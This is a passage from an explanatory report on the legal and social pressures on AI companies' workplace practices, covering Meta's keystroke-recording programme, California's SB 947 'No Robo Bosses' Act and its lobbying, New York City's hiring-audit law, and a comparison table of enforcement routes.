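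In some countries, staff can stop a system before it starts. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, a body elected by employees to represent them, to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the employer introduces a system without that agreement, the council can ask a court to halt it and does not have to show that the system has harmed anyone.

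### Meta under two legal systems

Meta wanted the same keystroke data from people doing similar work in the US and elsewhere, but it required only its American employees to have the software on their computers. This allows a fairly direct comparison between its American employees and those in other countries.

If Meta had kept the software off European machines out of respect for privacy, it would have had the same reason to spare its American staff. It might have begun in the United States to start small or to avoid mixing languages, but the legal explanation better fits its treatment of messages from Europe. Paul and Sterling, two Reuters reporters, saw a document in which Meta told staff abroad that the software would capture whatever they sent to an American colleague who had it.

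Meta also prepared a legal defence. Ireland's data protection regulator, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, told Paul and Sterling that Meta had described European employees' data and recordings of on-screen content as outside the tool's "primary purpose". Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, replied that even limited or indirect capture of employees' messages could break the law, because employees had written them to do their jobs. Meta also told staff that it would separate the data from their identities and so could not find or delete one person's records, although European law gives people a right to deletion. The company said it had considered and mitigated the risks and was committed to following the law.

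Law therefore seems to explain where Meta first drew the line, but not why it later let Americans pause the recording, since no American law had changed. The legal contrast between Europe and America is also limited, because California's privacy law gives employees of large companies some rights to see and delete their data. The comparison covers one programme at one company, so it cannot show how Google or Anthropic would behave.

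### American rules on hiring, dismissal and monitoring

Even when a rule is legally binding, its effect can depend on whether anyone checks for violations. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, since July 2023. The audit must be independent and no more than a year old, and employers must give candidates ten business days' notice. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

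California has three sets of rules, which apply in different circumstances. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, summarised two of them in a letter to the legislature. Civil-rights regulations in force since October 2025 forbid discriminatory automated systems in employment, including systems that only assist a human decision, and require employers to keep the records for four years. These regulations would cover a tool like the experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned in the 2010s after finding that it disadvantaged women.

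From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations apply to hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Employers must then explain the system in advance and generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. An employer avoids these duties if a human reviewer understands the system's output, considers other information and has authority to change the decision.

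From 1 July 2027, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses" Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, for example with personnel files or the employee's work, and the employer must tell the employee in writing. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text that Newsom signed on 30 September.

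Suppose Larkfield's software scores a support worker at 35 and drafts a termination notice. If a manager signs the notice without reading it, Larkfield breaks SB 947, and the privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply. If the manager studies the file and could have overruled the score, those regulations do not apply. SB 947 still applies if the score was the main reason for the dismissal, so Larkfield must give the worker a notice.

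The act also helps outsiders, who rarely know what happened. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for such a decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is small, though. If Larkfield's software unlawfully dismissed 100 people and each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalties would total $50,000. The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek damages.

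SB 947 is narrower than what Anthropic asks of customers, because it omits hiring, pay and promotion. It may also miss many data workers, because the final text protects "employees", while the June version expressly covered independent contractors. However, the bill defines an employer as anyone who controls wages, hours or working conditions, even indirectly, so a developer that closely directs a supplier's employees could be responsible for them.

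There is much less law on monitoring. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center as saying there are "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. This is a slight exaggeration, since New York State has required employers to give written notice of email and internet monitoring since 2022. Another law Newsom signed in September, AB 1883, bans employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions.

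Federal labour law forbids employers to spy on staff who are organising, even where there is no union. In 2022 the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal, but a successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. David Walton, a lawyer who advises employers, told Congress that AI monitoring tools "do not inherently threaten" workers' rights when employers have legitimate purposes and suitable safeguards (Walton 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*). He also urged employers to be fully open about such tools and to involve staff in adopting them. Meta fell short of that advice when it told staff they could not opt out of its programme.

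A lawsuit under general employment law can also indirectly show whether a company kept a promise. Toohey reported that when Meta launched the programme, it said the data was "not used for any other purpose" than training. The Irish Times' *Meta employees who sought leave were tagged by AI for mass lay-offs* (2026) describes a California lawsuit alleging that Meta used AI tools and monitoring data, including keystrokes, to choose whom to lay off. The allegation is unproven, and Meta had started recording only shortly before the lay-offs, which left little time to use the data this way. But the court can require Meta to hand over documents, and these might reveal whether it kept its promise, even though the case does not depend on that promise.

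### Lobbying on the "No Robo Bosses" Act

SB 947 was California's second attempt, after Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" on even the most innocuous tools. SB 7 would also have let workers sue, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7 (McNerney)*.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the groups that took a position on the new bill in June. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce and including the technology trade group TechNet argued that the bill would regulate low-risk tools, raise costs and have a "chilling effect" on tools that could reduce bias. Uber and Lyft opposed it under their own names, but no AI developer appeared on either side.

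The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to the bill's author on 25 August to oppose it. The group argued that California already had detailed rules on automated employment decisions, that regulators had deliberately limited their rules to decisions without real human involvement, and that the bill did not define "primarily relies". The last point is a good one, since an employer that combines a score with a manager's opinion may not know whether it must send a notice.

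OpenAI tells customers not to automate high-stakes employment actions without human review, which is close to the core of SB 947. Its trade group opposed the bill, but that is not necessarily inconsistent. The group objected to overlap and breadth and did not defend dismissal by software, and a member may disagree with its association. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Microsoft asked for the letter. OpenAI could have backed the principle separately, as Anthropic backed SB 53, but it is not known to have done so.

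The national union leader Liz Shuler described "a massive corporate lobbying campaign" in a press release by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), without naming any AI developer. Unions applied pressure too. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that they tied their support for a possible presidential run by Newsom to nine AI bills, and he signed seven of them. The final SB 947 still conceded a lot to employers. The June version required an independent investigation of a dismissal and gave workers a copy of their data, while the final act requires corroboration and a description of the data.

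### Pressure without law

Companies also change course when no authority has ordered them to.

| Change | Pressure shortly before | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped tying earned equity to silence (2024) | Press coverage | Anger among its staff |
| Anthropic relaxed its ban on AI in applications (July 2025) | Criticism in the press from February | The ban was hard to police |
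| xAI let some tutors wait for company laptops (July 2025) | Questions from Business Insider | It may have planned to supply them anyway |
| Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy (December 2025) | A campaign by AIWI | SB 53 was about to take effect |
| Meta allowed pauses and wider exemptions (June 2026) | A petition with over 1,500 signatures | The data was repetitive |
| Meta halted the recording (22 June 2026) | Discovery of the internal data exposure | Staff opposition had already raised the cost |

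A change that follows pressure may not have been caused by it, because the company may have been planning the change already or reacting to something outsiders could not see. The company's own explanation provides a little evidence of the cause. Hale (2026) reported in *'We have heard your concerns'* that Meta used those words in its June memo to staff, but an employer might well say that to take credit for a change it wanted anyway.

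Meta's two changes give slightly better evidence, because they concern the same programme. Protests won pauses and exemptions, but the recording stopped only after the data exposure. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, linked the halt to that exposure. Staff pressure probably changed the programme's terms, while the security failure ended it, at least for now.

Customers can strengthen or weaken a developer's commitments. A bank could write a developer's promise into its purchase contract and sue if the developer broke it. The Pentagon used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to drop restrictions, and Anthropic refused. Indexes that grade developers have the weakest record of enforcement so far. No reversal of a workplace policy has clearly followed a bad grade, perhaps because the best-known index covers little about the workplace.

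Even this kind of pressure often depends on law. Without the federal labour law that Meta's protesters cited on their flyers, the company could have fired employees over the petition, and fewer might have signed.

### Catastrophic risk and ordinary work

Among the AI commitments that companies write themselves, the enforceable ones mostly concern catastrophe, and monitoring and hiring are largely left to general employment law. The laws in California and Illinois that hold a developer to its published framework cover only catastrophic risk. A promise about recruiting or keystroke monitoring is enforceable only if it falls under laws on deception, investment or contracts, which legislators wrote for other purposes. The union agreement at ZeniMax is a rare exception.

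The claim is becoming less accurate for AI law as a whole. The EU, New York City and California all have rules specifically for AI at work, and some of these require what developers already ask of others. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to infer employees' emotions, with narrow exceptions. The EU's ban and California's AB 1883 impose a similar limit on the developers as employers, regardless of their usage policies.

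| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | Remedy | Reach at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | FTC | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Order; fines if broken | Limited |
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney general | Breach of framework or another duty, or a false statement on catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Internal model risks; some whistleblowers |
| SB 315 (Illinois; main duties from 2028) | Attorney general | Breach of framework, audit or reporting duties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much the same |
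| Securities law | SEC; investors | A material falsehood; usually also fault and loss | Damages; penalties | Only if it matters to investors |
| Employment contract | Employee | A definite promise that formed part of the contract | Usually damages | Yes, but disclaimers are common |
| Union contract | Union | Breach of its terms | Arbitrator's order | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Regulators | Banned use; from December 2027, breach of high-risk duties | Fines; orders | Yes |
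| EU data protection law | Regulators; employees | Unlawful use of personal data | Fines; orders; compensation | Yes |
| German works council | The council | Monitoring technology introduced without its agreement | Court order | Yes |
| New York City hiring law | City agency | No audit, summary or notice | $500 to $1,500 per violation | Hiring and promotion |
| SB 947 (California; from July 2027) | Labour commissioner; prosecutors | Use of an automated system; the employer must then justify it | $500 per violation; damages | Discipline and dismissal |
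| US labour law | Labour board, after a charge | Interference with organising | Order; reinstatement; back pay | Monitoring of organising |
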